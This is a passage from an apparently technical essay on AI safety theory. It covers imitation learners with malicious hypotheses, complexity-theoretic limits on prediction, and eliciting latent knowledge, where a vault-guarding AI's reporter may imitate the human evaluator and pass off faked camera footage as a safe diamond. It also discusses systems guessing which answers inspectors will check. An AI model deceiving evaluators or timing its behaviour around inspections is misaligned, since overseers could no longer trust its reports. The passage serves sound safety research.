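If the imitator still has both the true hypothesis and the malicious one when their predictions diverge, it asks for help. The theorem covers malicious hypotheses in the same way as innocent ones. But the true hypothesis may start with too little weight. If the malicious hypothesis has a program 20 bits shorter, its starting weight is about a million times larger. With α = 10⁻⁵, the imitator drops the true hypothesis. It then acts on the malicious one without asking, unless another hypothesis it has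 kept disagrees at that moment.

A smaller α prevents this but greatly weakens the bound on the sum of θₜ³. For a fixed tolerated risk, adding 20 bits to the truth's description makes both w and α about a million times smaller, which makes the bound about 10²⁴ times larger.

To address a related difficulty, Cohen and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator act alone for a while at the beginning. If the hypotheses that fail at each step hold half of the remaining weight, the true hypothesis can rise from a weight of one in a million to a leading position in about 20 steps. If a thousand equally weighted hypotheses instead fail one at a time, the true hypothesis only rises from 1/1,000 to 1/500 in 500 steps. This training period has no effect on a hypothesis that fails only after the period ends.

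Another reply is that many hypotheses that depart from the truth late must be longer than the truth. A program that follows the truth until step t and then does something else must contain the truth, the value of t and the change in behaviour. If this takes 40 extra bits, the program has less than a trillionth of the truth's weight. With α = 10⁻⁸, the imitator never keeps such a program, so the program causes no requests.

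The objection therefore depends on bad hypotheses that predict just as well with a shorter program. Such a program might simulate an intelligent agent that works out what the demonstrator will do and cooperates until it can gain from stopping. Nobody knows whether such programs are shorter than an honest model of the demonstrator. Bengio and colleagues expect mechanisms that could support a complicated harmful plan to be rare under a broad prior. But the true hypothesis is rare too, so the risk depends on how much weight the bad hypotheses have compared with the true one.

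### Replacing the posterior with a network

Cohen's imitator has to compare the weights of all its hypotheses at every step. This comparison is computable if the hypotheses are programs that run in linear time. But the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length, so nobody could run the imitator with a rich set of hypotheses.

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed training a network to estimate the posterior, and listed doing so efficiently as an open problem. They also asked how to stop an agent from learning to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. Finding the kept hypotheses is much harder than estimating the posterior.

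A substitute that takes less computation is to train several networks and ask a human when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and others in which an imitator that used this kind of rule was more robust. But networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake, in which case they won't disagree and the human won't be asked.

LawZero also assumes convergence only on most questions. Suppose a network matches the posterior exactly except on the very rare questions that contain the 40-bit code. For a proposed action described with the code, the network could output a risk near zero even if every hypothesis gave a 99% chance of harm. The exact maximum over the kept hypotheses would have blocked that action.

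## Why an efficient and nearly perfect predictor is hard to rule out

Writing down an efficient predictor for some class of questions is enough to show that one exists, but ruling one out requires a proof that every fast procedure fails, including those nobody has thought of. Computer scientists call such a result a lower bound, and they don't have one for most interesting problems.

The diagonal argument gives only a limited lower bound. A fast predictor's diagonal sequence takes only somewhat longer to produce than the predictor's guesses, so a slower but still efficient predictor can get every bit right. A sequence that defeats all efficient predictors in this way must take more than polynomial time to produce. If a fast process generates the answers, ruling out an efficient and nearly perfect predictor requires solving one of the main open problems in computer science.

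### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

A one-way function f is easy to compute, but no efficient procedure can invert it on typical outputs. More exactly, for every efficient randomized procedure A and every polynomial p,

$$\Pr_r\big[f(A(f(r))) = f(r)\big] < \frac{1}{p(n)}$$

for all sufficiently large n, where r is a random string of n bits. A succeeds if it finds any input that produces the given output.

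Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but there are candidates. One is multiplying two large primes, which is quick, while no published method efficiently recovers the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, also list discrete logarithms and lattice problems, and note that a quantum computer could break factoring and discrete logarithms.

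A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. This means that, for every polynomial p, the probability that a test accepts the generator's output differs from the probability that it accepts coin tosses by less than 1/p(n). Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, 2026).

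Suppose a generator stretches a 100-bit seed to a million bits, and a predictor guesses each bit before seeing it. With unlimited computation, the predictor can run the generator on all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, keep the seeds whose output matches the bits so far, and guess the next bit that most of them produce. This is the halving method, so the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes in a million guesses.

If the generator is secure, no efficient predictor does usefully better than chance. Suppose one guessed the 5,000th bit correctly 51% of the time. It could be used to test for randomness by giving it the first 4,999 bits of a string and accepting the string if its guess for the next bit is right. The test would accept 51% of the generator's strings but only 50% of random ones, and a gap that large would mean the generator isn't secure. An efficient predictor therefore gets about half a million bits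 wrong, even though a short program and 100 bits determine the whole sequence.

("Secure" and "efficient" describe what happens as the seed gets longer, so they don't settle the case of 100 bits. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ seeds a second would get through all of them in about 40,000 years. On the other hand, a method that takes n³⁰ steps counts as efficient, but for n = 100 that is 10⁶⁰ steps, far more than trying every seed.)

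### Extrapolating every efficient source

In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin connected one-way functions to prediction in general. Their theorem is about samplers, which are efficient programs that turn random bits into an output, such as a simulated year of weather. An extrapolator for a sampler takes the first part of an output and produces a continuation with nearly the right probabilities. Impagliazzo and Levin showed that every sampler has an efficient extrapolator, a condition called universal extrapolation, if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

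One direction has a short proof. Suppose f is a one-way function, and let a sampler print f(r) followed by r, for a random input r. An extrapolator that is given f(r) has to continue with an input that f maps to f(r), so it would invert f.

For the other direction, suppose there are no one-way functions. The map from r to the first part of M's output is easy to compute, so some efficient procedure can invert it and find random bits that would have produced what the predictor has seen. But that procedure might always find one of the rare strings that lead to snow, so the extrapolator needs to sample almost evenly from all the strings that fit. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that efficient procedures can do this if they can invert every function. The extrapolator samples an r, runs M forward and reads off the continuation. If 30% of the strings that fit lead to rain the next day,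 about 30% of the continuations will have rain, and 10,000 repetitions give the probability to within about one percentage point.

Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions*, state the condition formally. For every sampler M and every polynomial p, there must be an efficient procedure N with

$$\Delta\big(\,(N(M(r)),\,M(r)),\ (r,\,M(r))\,\big) \ \le\ \frac{1}{p(n)},$$

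where Δ is the statistical distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. N may use some extra stored information for each length n.

The guarantee is an average over the sampler's outputs, so N may fail badly on a set of histories with total probability up to 1/p(n). If the flawed predictor's secret code had n bits instead of 40, its failure pattern would have probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is smaller than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p once n is large enough. So even if universal extrapolation is possible, it wouldn't rule out such a flaw.

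The condition also has to hold only for infinitely many lengths n. An ordinary one-way function resists inversion at all sufficiently large lengths. If no such function exists, inversion and extrapolation work at infinitely many lengths, but those lengths could be very far apart. Getting extrapolation at every large length requires assuming that there are also no infinitely-often one-way functions, which need to resist inversion only at infinitely many lengths.

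The theorem applies to each sampler separately, so it is hard to prove even a single source unpredictable. Suppose somebody proved, for some process that a fast randomized program can imitate, that every efficient predictor stays more than 1/p(n) away from the true probabilities at all large sizes. If one-way functions didn't exist, an extrapolator would come closer than that at some of those sizes. The proof would therefore also establish that one-way functions exist, which nobody has been able to prove.

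### Five possible worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, and mathematicians could not determine which one we live in. The worlds differ in how hard the problems in NP are and in whether cryptography is possible. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which an efficient procedure can check a proposed solution, and P is the class of yes/no problems that an efficient procedure can solve.

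| World | Problems in NP | One-way functions | Universal extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | easy | don't exist | possible |
| Heuristica | sometimes hard, but easy on average | don't exist | possible |
| Pessiland | hard on average | don't exist | possible |
| Minicrypt | hard on average | exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | impossible |
| Cryptomania | hard on average | exist, and so does public-key encryption | impossible |

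Most cryptographers think we live in Cryptomania, because decades of attacks on the best candidates have failed. But Goldberg and colleagues write that we still don't know which world we live in.

Pessiland has hard problems, yet every efficient source there is predictable. Both can be true because Pessiland has no one-way functions, which are equivalent to an efficient way of generating hard problems *together with their solutions*. Somebody in Pessiland can write puzzles that nobody, including the writer, can solve. But if a fast process produces both the puzzle and the answer, a predictor can find the answer too. Questions whose answers no fast process produces could still be hard.

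A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, because in Algorithmica, where P = NP, inverses that can be checked efficiently can also be found efficiently. Such a proof would therefore have to overcome every known obstacle to proving P ≠ NP. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that arguments that treat programs as black boxes can't settle the question. Such arguments remain valid when all programs can consult the same outside source of answers, but some sources make P equal to NP and others make them different. Diagonal arguments are usually of this kind, since they only run a program and reverse its output. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that a family of algebraic methods that avoid this limitation can't settle the question either.

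Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another obstacle, which affects proofs that small circuits can't compute some function. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and every efficient procedure has one of polynomial size for each input length. Many of these proofs contain an efficient test that accepts at least half of all functions and rejects every function with a small circuit. But if sufficiently secure one-way functions exist, no such test can exist, because some small circuits compute functions that an efficient test can't distinguish from random ones. Any proof that relies on such a test would then fail.

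Progress has been slow even on very simple circuits. A threshold unit outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough, and Goldberg and colleagues describe circuits of these units as a discrete analogue of neural networks. Researchers still haven't been able to prove that any explicit function needs more than polynomially many units in a two-layer circuit.

Proving P ≠ NP wouldn't exclude universal extrapolation, because P ≠ NP is also true in Heuristica and Pessiland. One would still have to show that a fast predictor could be used to solve hard problems in NP. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (2025), Hirahara and Nanashima review a result by Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao on why this is difficult. A proof that fixes all the predictor's questions in advance can't work for the standard model of learning from examples unless there are short interactive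 proofs that a problem in NP has no solution. Most complexity theorists doubt that such interactive proofs exist.

### When nobody has described the source

An extrapolator in Impagliazzo and Levin's sense may depend on the sampler, but a predictor of the real world isn't given the program that generates its observations. Impagliazzo and Levin suggested that this needn't matter, but didn't give details. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) gave the details in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*.

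Their main setting is like a conversation. Alice and Bob share a secret of s bits and exchange messages, perhaps changing their behaviour as they go, while Eve listens and tries to work out what comes next. An earlier learner by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum needed to know Alice's and Bob's programs. Hirahara and Nanashima's doesn't, and it works efficiently if and only if there are no infinitely-often one-way functions. After observing on the order of

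$$\frac{s}{\varepsilon^2\,\delta}$$

messages, Eve can forecast a randomly chosen message to within a statistical distance of ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The method applies extrapolation to a sampler that runs a random program for a limited time. In the resulting mixture of programs, a source with an s-bit program has a weight of about 2⁻ˢ, so a version of Solomonoff's bound applies. In the ideal case, with yes/no messages and a source with a 1,000-bit program, on average at most about a tenth of 350,000 forecasts are off by more than 10 percentage points.

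Hirahara and Nanashima also give a kind of worst-case guarantee, based on a measure called computational depth. A string is deep if it has a short description but fast programs are very unlikely to print it. The running time of their learners grows exponentially with the depth of the data, so they are efficient on every shallow history, including one chosen by an opponent. An opponent with limited time can rarely produce a deep one. If its program runs for t steps, the chance that its output has depth above k is at most about t/2ᵏ. For a trillion steps, the chance of a depth above 60 is roughly one in a million, up to a constant factor.

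The existence of one-way functions also depends on how hard it is to compress data. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within t steps. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if this number is "mildly hard" to compute, meaning that for some fixed polynomial p, every efficient procedure gets it wrong for at least a 1/p(n) fraction of strings of length n.

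Computing the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within t steps would break a pseudorandom generator, because the million bits from a 100-bit seed have a program of perhaps a few thousand bits, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The full proof has to do more, because a procedure that is right about most strings could be wrong about exactly the generator's outputs. For the converse, Liu and Pass define a function that takes a length ℓ and a program, runs the first ℓ bits of the program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever they print. Someone who could invert this function could find a string's shortest program by trying each ℓ in turn, starting from the smallest, until the inversion gave a program that prints the string.

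For a random 1,000-bit string, the guess that its complexity is 1,000 bits is correct to within about 10 bits 99.9% of the time. An efficient procedure that did even slightly better than such guesses would break one-way functions and so make every efficient source predictable.

In *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension*, Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues (2024) measure how predictable an infinite sequence is by how well a gambler can do betting on each bit. Without time limits, a sequence is as predictable as it is compressible. But if one-way functions exist, some sequences have very short descriptions that can be expanded quickly, yet no efficient gambler can win on them at odds even slightly worse than fair.

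Hirahara and Nanashima's 2025 paper extends the positive results from a typical source to every source with a program of at most s bits. This requires the stronger assumption that an efficient procedure can estimate time-bounded complexity for every string. One version of their predictor needs a number of rounds proportional to ε⁻⁶δ⁻⁵, which is 10¹¹ when ε and δ are both 10%, before multiplying by s and other factors. Another version needs far fewer rounds, but its running time grows very quickly as δ shrinks.

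The same paper describes a family of efficient predictors that requires no unproven assumption. If any efficient procedure can predict the bits of a source to within any fixed accuracy, so can a member of this family. The family fails on a secure generator, but so does every other efficient predictor. A member's failure doesn't prove that a source is unpredictable, because each member has its own time limit and one with a longer limit might succeed.

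*Learning with Simulators* (2026) avoids the problem in a similar way. Running a random program is easy, but computing the probability that random programs print a given string can, roughly speaking, be done efficiently only if one-way functions don't exist. The paper's learner doesn't need to compute that probability, because it only has to run such programs approximately as often as chance would. According to the paper's title, the learner has "no regret". Low regret is compatible with one-way functions, because a predictor that guesses at chance on the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has little regret against other efficient predictors.

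These results are about ordinary programs, but simulating the world may require a quantum computer. In *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States*, Hiroka, Hsieh and Shirakawa (2026) consider sources whose successive outputs may be entangled. With unlimited computation, a learner again needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) rounds. For efficient learners, "one-way puzzles" take the place of one-way functions. An efficient quantum procedure can generate such a puzzle together with a valid answer, but none can find a valid answer from the puzzle alone.

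If one-way puzzles exist, at least in the infinitely-often sense, no efficient quantum learner can predict all these sources within the number of rounds considered. The converse also holds when the learner sees and predicts only classical measurement results, so proving that efficient quantum predictors must fail at this task would prove that one-way puzzles exist. The converse is still open for predicting the quantum states themselves.

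### If one-way functions do exist

A proof that one-way functions exist would imply that some efficient sources are unpredictable. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains a related consequence for questions that a predictor can answer in any order. No efficient method could learn every function that has a small circuit, even if the method could choose its own training questions and the test questions were uniformly random. The hard functions are pseudorandom, meaning that each has a secret key and someone without the key can't efficiently distinguish the function's answers from coin tosses.

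Allowing some errors doesn't make prediction much easier. Goldberg and colleagues compare five kinds of learning, from extrapolating sequences down to guessing slightly better than chance on average over both the rule and the questions. If secure cryptography exists, no efficient general-purpose method can do any of the five.

This doesn't imply that any particular question about the world is hard. To extend the result to next month's grain prices, for example, someone would have to show that a fast way of predicting them could be used to break a one-way function. Nobody has shown this, and grain prices aren't generated by a cryptographic process. Goldberg and colleagues explain the success of machine learning similarly. Their results concern unrestricted circuits, and practical systems don't come with guarantees that cover all such circuits.

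It can also be possible to predict everything that matters about a source without being able to predict its individual outputs. Suppose a casino uses a secure generator to decide a million even-money bets of £1, and the casino has a 52.5% chance of winning each one. No efficient predictor can predict the next bet much better than by always guessing that the casino wins, but the casino's total profit will be within £2,000 of £50,000 about 95% of the time. How hard a question is also depends on what the predictor knows, since anyone who has the generator's seed can predict every bet.

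### Chaos and other physical limits

People often cite physics to argue that nobody could predict the world. The best-known argument is based on chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. In a simple example, a point x between 0 and 1 moves at each step to the fractional part of 2x. Each step doubles any error in the starting position, so someone who knows 50 binary digits of x can say which half of the interval the point is in for 50 steps, but knows nothing about its position after that.

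But this is a limit on information, and it doesn't rule out an efficient and nearly perfect predictor. Predicting one more step ahead takes one more digit of measurement, and the calculation is trivial. When the digits run out, a perfect predictor gives each half a 50% chance of coming next, which is the right forecast. The average position over many steps is still easy to forecast, and a predictor that can measure again each day doesn't need to see far ahead. Real weather may be harder to predict. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small-scale errors could spread so fast that even arbitrarily precise measurements would allow forecasts only a finite time ahead, but this too would be a loss of information.

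Quantum mechanics also limits information. On the usual interpretation, nothing determines when a particular radioactive atom will decay, so the perfect forecast is the true probability of decay, which physicists can compute.

David Wolpert proved in 2008 that no device inside a universe can correctly answer every question about that universe. His proof doesn't depend on the laws of physics or the device's speed. It applies the diagonal argument to physical devices, using questions about the device's own answer, such as "Will you answer no to this question?" Wolpert also showed that two devices whose settings can vary independently can't each predict everything about the other. These theorems don't rule out a device that correctly answers all questions about floods, markets or chemistry, or one that errs only on a few contrived questions.

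Physics does limit brute force. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a bound Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. If trying each seed means erasing at least one bit, trying all 100-bit seeds takes at least a megawatt-hour, which is affordable, but trying all 256-bit seeds would take the sun's entire output for more than 10²² years. Computers that never erase anything could in principle avoid this limit. The calculation also applies only to searching through the seeds. A method that needed just a billion steps would use hardly any energy, and ruling out such a method again requires proving lower bounds.

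### Safety arguments that rely on bad predictions

Some safety arguments assume that a system couldn't predict something well enough to do harm. The thing predicted might be the timing of an inspection, the consequences of a plan, or what a human evaluator will believe. If the assumption is that no efficient system could make the prediction, and a fast process produces the thing to be predicted, then in general nobody can prove the assumption from the system's limited computing power alone. The lack of a proof doesn't mean that such a system exists, and an argument that needs a nearly perfect predictor to be possible is equally unproved.

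Evidence from existing systems is useful but can go out of date quickly, as it did when the best bots nearly caught up with the professional forecasters on Metaculus.

A premise about missing information can be much stronger, because more computation can't make up for too little data. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that even with unlimited computation, any universal predictor needs a number of observations at least proportional to s/ε² for a source with an s-bit program.

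Suppose inspectors check 1% of a system's answers, and their safety argument depends on the system being unable to tell which ones. If they choose by intuition, no theorem guarantees this, and a system that has seen many past choices might learn the inspectors' habits. If they use a pseudorandom generator, the guarantee holds if the generator is secure and its seed stays secret. If they toss physical coins after the system has answered, the system's best possible forecast is a 1% chance of inspection for every answer, in all five of Impagliazzo's worlds.

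## How a perfect predictor can still give false answers

Nobody can currently prove that an efficient, nearly perfect predictor is impossible, so suppose somebody builds one for camera images. Even if its forecasts are correct in every pixel, they could still mislead the people who rely on them, because a camera can show a diamond that is no longer there.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. The system includes a predictor that takes the video so far and a possible plan, and forecasts the video that would follow if the system carried out the plan. Many plans are too complicated for people to understand, so people judge them by the forecast videos, and the system chooses a plan whose video they like.

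Suppose the system considers a million plans for stopping an expert thief. Three of them keep the diamond safe, and 40 lose it but leave a convincing fake on the pedestal or a false picture on the camera. With the rest, people can see that the diamond is gone. The 43 forecasts that appear to show a safe diamond are equally reassuring, so a system that chooses among them at random loses the diamond 93% of the time. The predictor hasn't made a mistake, and to forecast the picture correctly it presumably had to take the fake into account. Facts that a predictor uses in this way but doesn't include in its output are its latent knowledge.

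The problem of extracting these facts from the predictor is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The natural approach is to add a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest reporter would answer "no" for all 40 bad plans, and people could reject those plans without understanding how the trick worked.

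### Two reporters with the same training record

For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both use Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend directly on which. Someone who knows some of the variables can use it to work out probabilities for the others. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

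One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It looks through the points in space for the diamond and answers accordingly. Another, the human simulator, takes only the plan and the video from the predictor and answers with what a person who saw them would believe.

To train a reporter, people label situations that are simple enough for them to be sure what happened. If they label 10,000 situations correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both get a perfect score, so the data don't favour either. If they mislabel 20, the translator is marked wrong on those 20 and the simulator on none, so training favours the simulator. The two reporters disagree only when tampering would fool a person, and then the simulator's answer is that the diamond is safe.

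A clean test record doesn't help, because people can't label tampering that they can't detect, so the tests never include those questions.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) formalizes this as a theorem. It describes training with causal influence diagrams, graphs that show how variables affect one another and what information is available for each decision. In the main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can't observe whether the sun was shining, so the training reward can't depend on it directly. The theorem states that no training strategy that uses only feedback on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. A strategy that doesn't favour any of several equally capable agents may produce one that simulates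 the evaluation instead of an honest one.

Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, such as LawZero's Scientist AI. But the theorem doesn't give the probability that training will go wrong, and it would still hold if training produced an honest reporter 999 times in 1,000.

Better data can rule out some human simulators. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. A human operator exploits one and then labels the resulting video, while an observer checks three others and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the question wrong, so training penalizes it. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, gets it right. That reporter will still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

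Even if AI assistants teach people more physics, a predictor trained with limited compute could still use facts that people don't understand. Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network may find useful patterns with much less compute than any process that also explains them to people. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

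### One plausible failure is enough

Christiano and colleagues test ideas for ELK in a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker describes a predictor for which that training might fail, and the bad reporter it could produce. The builder may answer that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would produce the honest reporter instead. If neither answer works, the researchers reject the proposal, even if the breaker's predictor is unlikely to exist.

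The breaker must describe a clear failure, in which the question is about something concrete, the answer is plainly wrong, and the system used the correct answer in its own calculations. One such failure is a reporter saying the diamond is in the vault while the predictor forecasts the video by tracking the thief who is carrying the diamond away.

Paul Christiano explains the approach in *My research methodology*. He alternates between thinking of a plausible training method and thinking of a plausible story about how it leads to disaster. Some stories fail when he adds detail. In one, an AI simulates the whole world atom by atom, and people can't find familiar objects in its model. This story is impossible because the world contains the computer that runs the simulation, and no computer can simulate itself in full detail. Christiano then replaces it with a story about an AI that models only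 parts of the world in an unfamiliar way, and the same difficulty arises.

This is an informal worst-case standard over predictors, since the game covers only those that somebody has thought of. Christiano hopes at best for a method backed by convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a counterexample, and he doesn't expect a proof of safety.

He also gives practical reasons for the approach. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, so researchers can test ideas on paper much faster than by experiment. And a method that works only while people can outsmart AI systems might stop working soon after the systems improve, leaving little time to find another.

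### Four proposals and the reporters that defeat them

If the two reporters give the same answers in training, their losses are equal. The builder can try to separate them by adding a penalty to the loss that depends on how the reporter computes its answers. Training then selects the reporter with the smaller penalty.

One proposal is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to model all of a person's beliefs that are relevant to the question, while the translator needs only a dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets bigger. Suppose a model of the evaluator takes 10 billion bits, and the dictionary takes 10 bits for each variable in the predictor. With 100 million variables, the dictionary takes 1 billion bits, so the penalty favours the translator. With 10 billion variables, it takes 100 billion bits, so the penalty favours the simulator.

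Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that models the world in terms of fields. To say how many people are in a room, the translator has to translate fields into atoms, atoms into molecules and molecules into bodies. They admit that this example isn't very realistic and can't grow forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. The counterexample only requires the dictionary to become longer than the description of the evaluator at some size.

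Another proposal is to penalise computation. The simulator has to infer the causes of what the video shows, as a person would, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. This fails if the lookup takes more computation than the inference. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables and the answer depends on half of them, the translator needs at least 5 trillion steps. If a simulator can work out the evaluator's conclusion in a trillion steps, the penalty favours the simulator.

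Inferring causes from evidence is sometimes hard. If the video shows an encrypted message, no reporter may be able to work out what it says. But the message doesn't help distinguish the simulator from the translator if neither can decipher it. The builder needs questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether someone could construct a training set with enough of them. They found this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones because such a training set might be possible.

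A more refined version also penalizes the reporter for every step of the predictor's calculation that it waits for. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the camera later reveals the theft. But suppose a thief first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. The predictor then computes what people will believe before it computes whether the theft happens. A bad reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as the predictor has computed either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

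People could also require a reporter's answers to be consistent across situations. Suppose a thief repeatedly puts up a screen that shows the diamond. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. If the camera takes 30 frames a second, the sixth attempt can fit between two frames. The translator answers "stolen" every time. The simulator switches to "safe" at the sixth attempt, although the theft has hardly changed, so a penalty on sudden changes would distinguish it from the translator.

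This requires a definition of when two situations are nearly the same. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers using the distance between the predictor's internal states. But if the predictor stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences, adding the word "not" changes the list only slightly, yet the new list may describe a very different world. The translator's answers should then be very different too.

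A more general objection to other consistency checks is that a false story can be consistent. The claims that nobody touched the camera, that the thief left with nothing and that the diamond is on its pedestal fit together even if all three are false. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter can always find some false story that passes the checks, because otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. They also assume that finding such a story can take little computation, since the difficulty depends mostly on what people know and can check. They call this argument far from watertight. If the checks compare many situations at once, telling a consistent false story might take more computation than telling the truth.

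The last of the four proposals is to reward reporters whose answers vary. If two situations produce the same video but the thief has the diamond in only one of them, the translator's answers differ while the simulator's don't. But a bad reporter can add irrelevant variation. If the video would leave the evaluator 90% sure that the diamond is safe, the reporter can use unrelated digits from the predictor's internal state to randomize its answers, saying "stolen" in a tenth of such cases. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state, but the variation has nothing to do with the diamond. To do this, the reporter needs a way to work out the evaluator's probabilities and sample from them without much computation.

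Several entrants in ARC's ELK contest suggested rewarding only useful variation, such as variation that helps another AI reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A reporter could satisfy this by using its answers as a code. Its answers to twenty yes/no questions that nobody can check, such as questions about the far side of the moon, can carry 20 bits about the predictor's state, whatever the true answers are. ARC received 197 proposals and found none that solved the problem. It awarded $274,000, including prizes for ideas like this one that could be defeated only by adding a further pessimistic assumption.

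### How cheap is a model of the evaluator?

All these counterexamples need a bad reporter that can model the evaluator without much complexity or computation. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists this among the features that make ELK hard. The human's model of the world is simpler than the predictor's, and reasoning in it to answer the training questions is easy. Direct translation can be arbitrarily more complex or computationally demanding. If imitating the evaluator were always more demanding than translating, a penalty on complexity or computation would be enough to rule out these bad reporters.

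The assumption is hard to dismiss because evaluators are limited. If a person labels a video in ten minutes, a brain has produced that label in ten minutes. A program that imitates the brain well enough would have a fixed size and running time, however large the predictor became. A reporter for a language model might not even need to build such a program from scratch, because predicting what people write already requires some model of what they believe.

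An evaluator with many AI assistants would take more computation to imitate. With enough help, the evaluator might be right about everything, and then imitating it would do no harm. But the Alignment Research Center points out that showing either would require a new argument. Proving that no program can produce the same labels with little computation would also require a kind of lower bound that complexity theorists still lack.

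The counterexamples show that the penalties alone don't guarantee honesty, but they don't show that training is likely to produce the human simulator. A guarantee would require testing the particular network to find out which of the two reporters incurs the smaller penalty. It would also require knowing that gradient descent finds that reporter first, which isn't always the case.

### When nothing can tell a real event from a fake

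In the cases so far, an honest reporter exists, and the difficulty is getting training to find it. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a worse possibility, in which two causes can lead a predictor to the same forecast and no efficient procedure can determine which one did. Its main example is a test for prime numbers.

To apply Fermat's test to a number n, pick a random whole number a below n and check whether

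$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n,$$

which means that $a^n$ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. A computer can check this quickly even for very large n, by repeated squaring. Every prime passes. The number 15 fails for a = 2, because 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8.

But 561 passes for every a, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. If p is one of these three primes and doesn't divide a, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Since p − 1 is 2, 10 or 16, all of which divide 560, $a^{560}$ also leaves a remainder of 1, so $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as a. If p does divide a, both remainders are 0. So $a^{561} - a$ is divisible by all three primes, and therefore by 561. Composite numbers that pass for every a are called Carmichael numbers, and there are only 43 of them below a million, compared with 78,498 primes.

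Someone who had seen only random numbers might therefore treat "passes the test" as meaning "is prime". This would work well until they searched for a number with some further property. For example, no prime above 100 is a multiple of 17, so a search for a multiple of 17 above 100 that always passes would return 561.

In the vault example, passing the test corresponds to the camera showing a diamond. Primes correspond to plans that keep the diamond safe, and Carmichael numbers to plans that fake the picture. Random plans that produce the picture might nearly always do so because the diamond is there. But a search for plans that also defeat an expert thief could find mostly plans that fake the picture. If the predictor's calculation resembled Fermat's test, it would predict the picture correctly without containing any usable sign of whether the diamond was really there.

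If no efficient honest reporter exists, a training method that rewards honesty would be useless, because gradient descent couldn't find one. Researchers couldn't find one either, even if they understood every step of the predictor's calculation.

Primes are only a partial example, because better tests than Fermat's exist. The Miller–Rabin test uses the fact that, for an odd prime n, 1 and n − 1 are the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. But mathematicians had Fermat's test long before they found efficient tests of this kind in the 1970s, and there is no obvious automatic way to turn Fermat's test into one of them. A training process might likewise find a good predictor without finding the test that separates real events from fakes.

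Christiano, who wrote the post, knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and no known efficient procedure can tell them apart. He still gave only about a 20% chance that such mechanisms can always be told apart, in a sense strong enough to rule out this problem. That claim covers all possible calculations and would be very surprising if true. Not having found an exception is weak evidence for it while nobody has precisely defined "different mechanisms".

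If they can't always be distinguished, people could try to make fooling the cameras harder than doing the task. Christiano thinks this might work for a long time but finds it an unstable basis for safety. Another hope is that a system can deceive a well-protected camera only by trying to, and that the part that tries can tell the difference even when the predictor can't. It may be right to say that such a predictor doesn't know whether the diamond is real, and so has no latent knowledge to report, but the owner would still lose the diamond.

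### Objections to planning for the worst predictor

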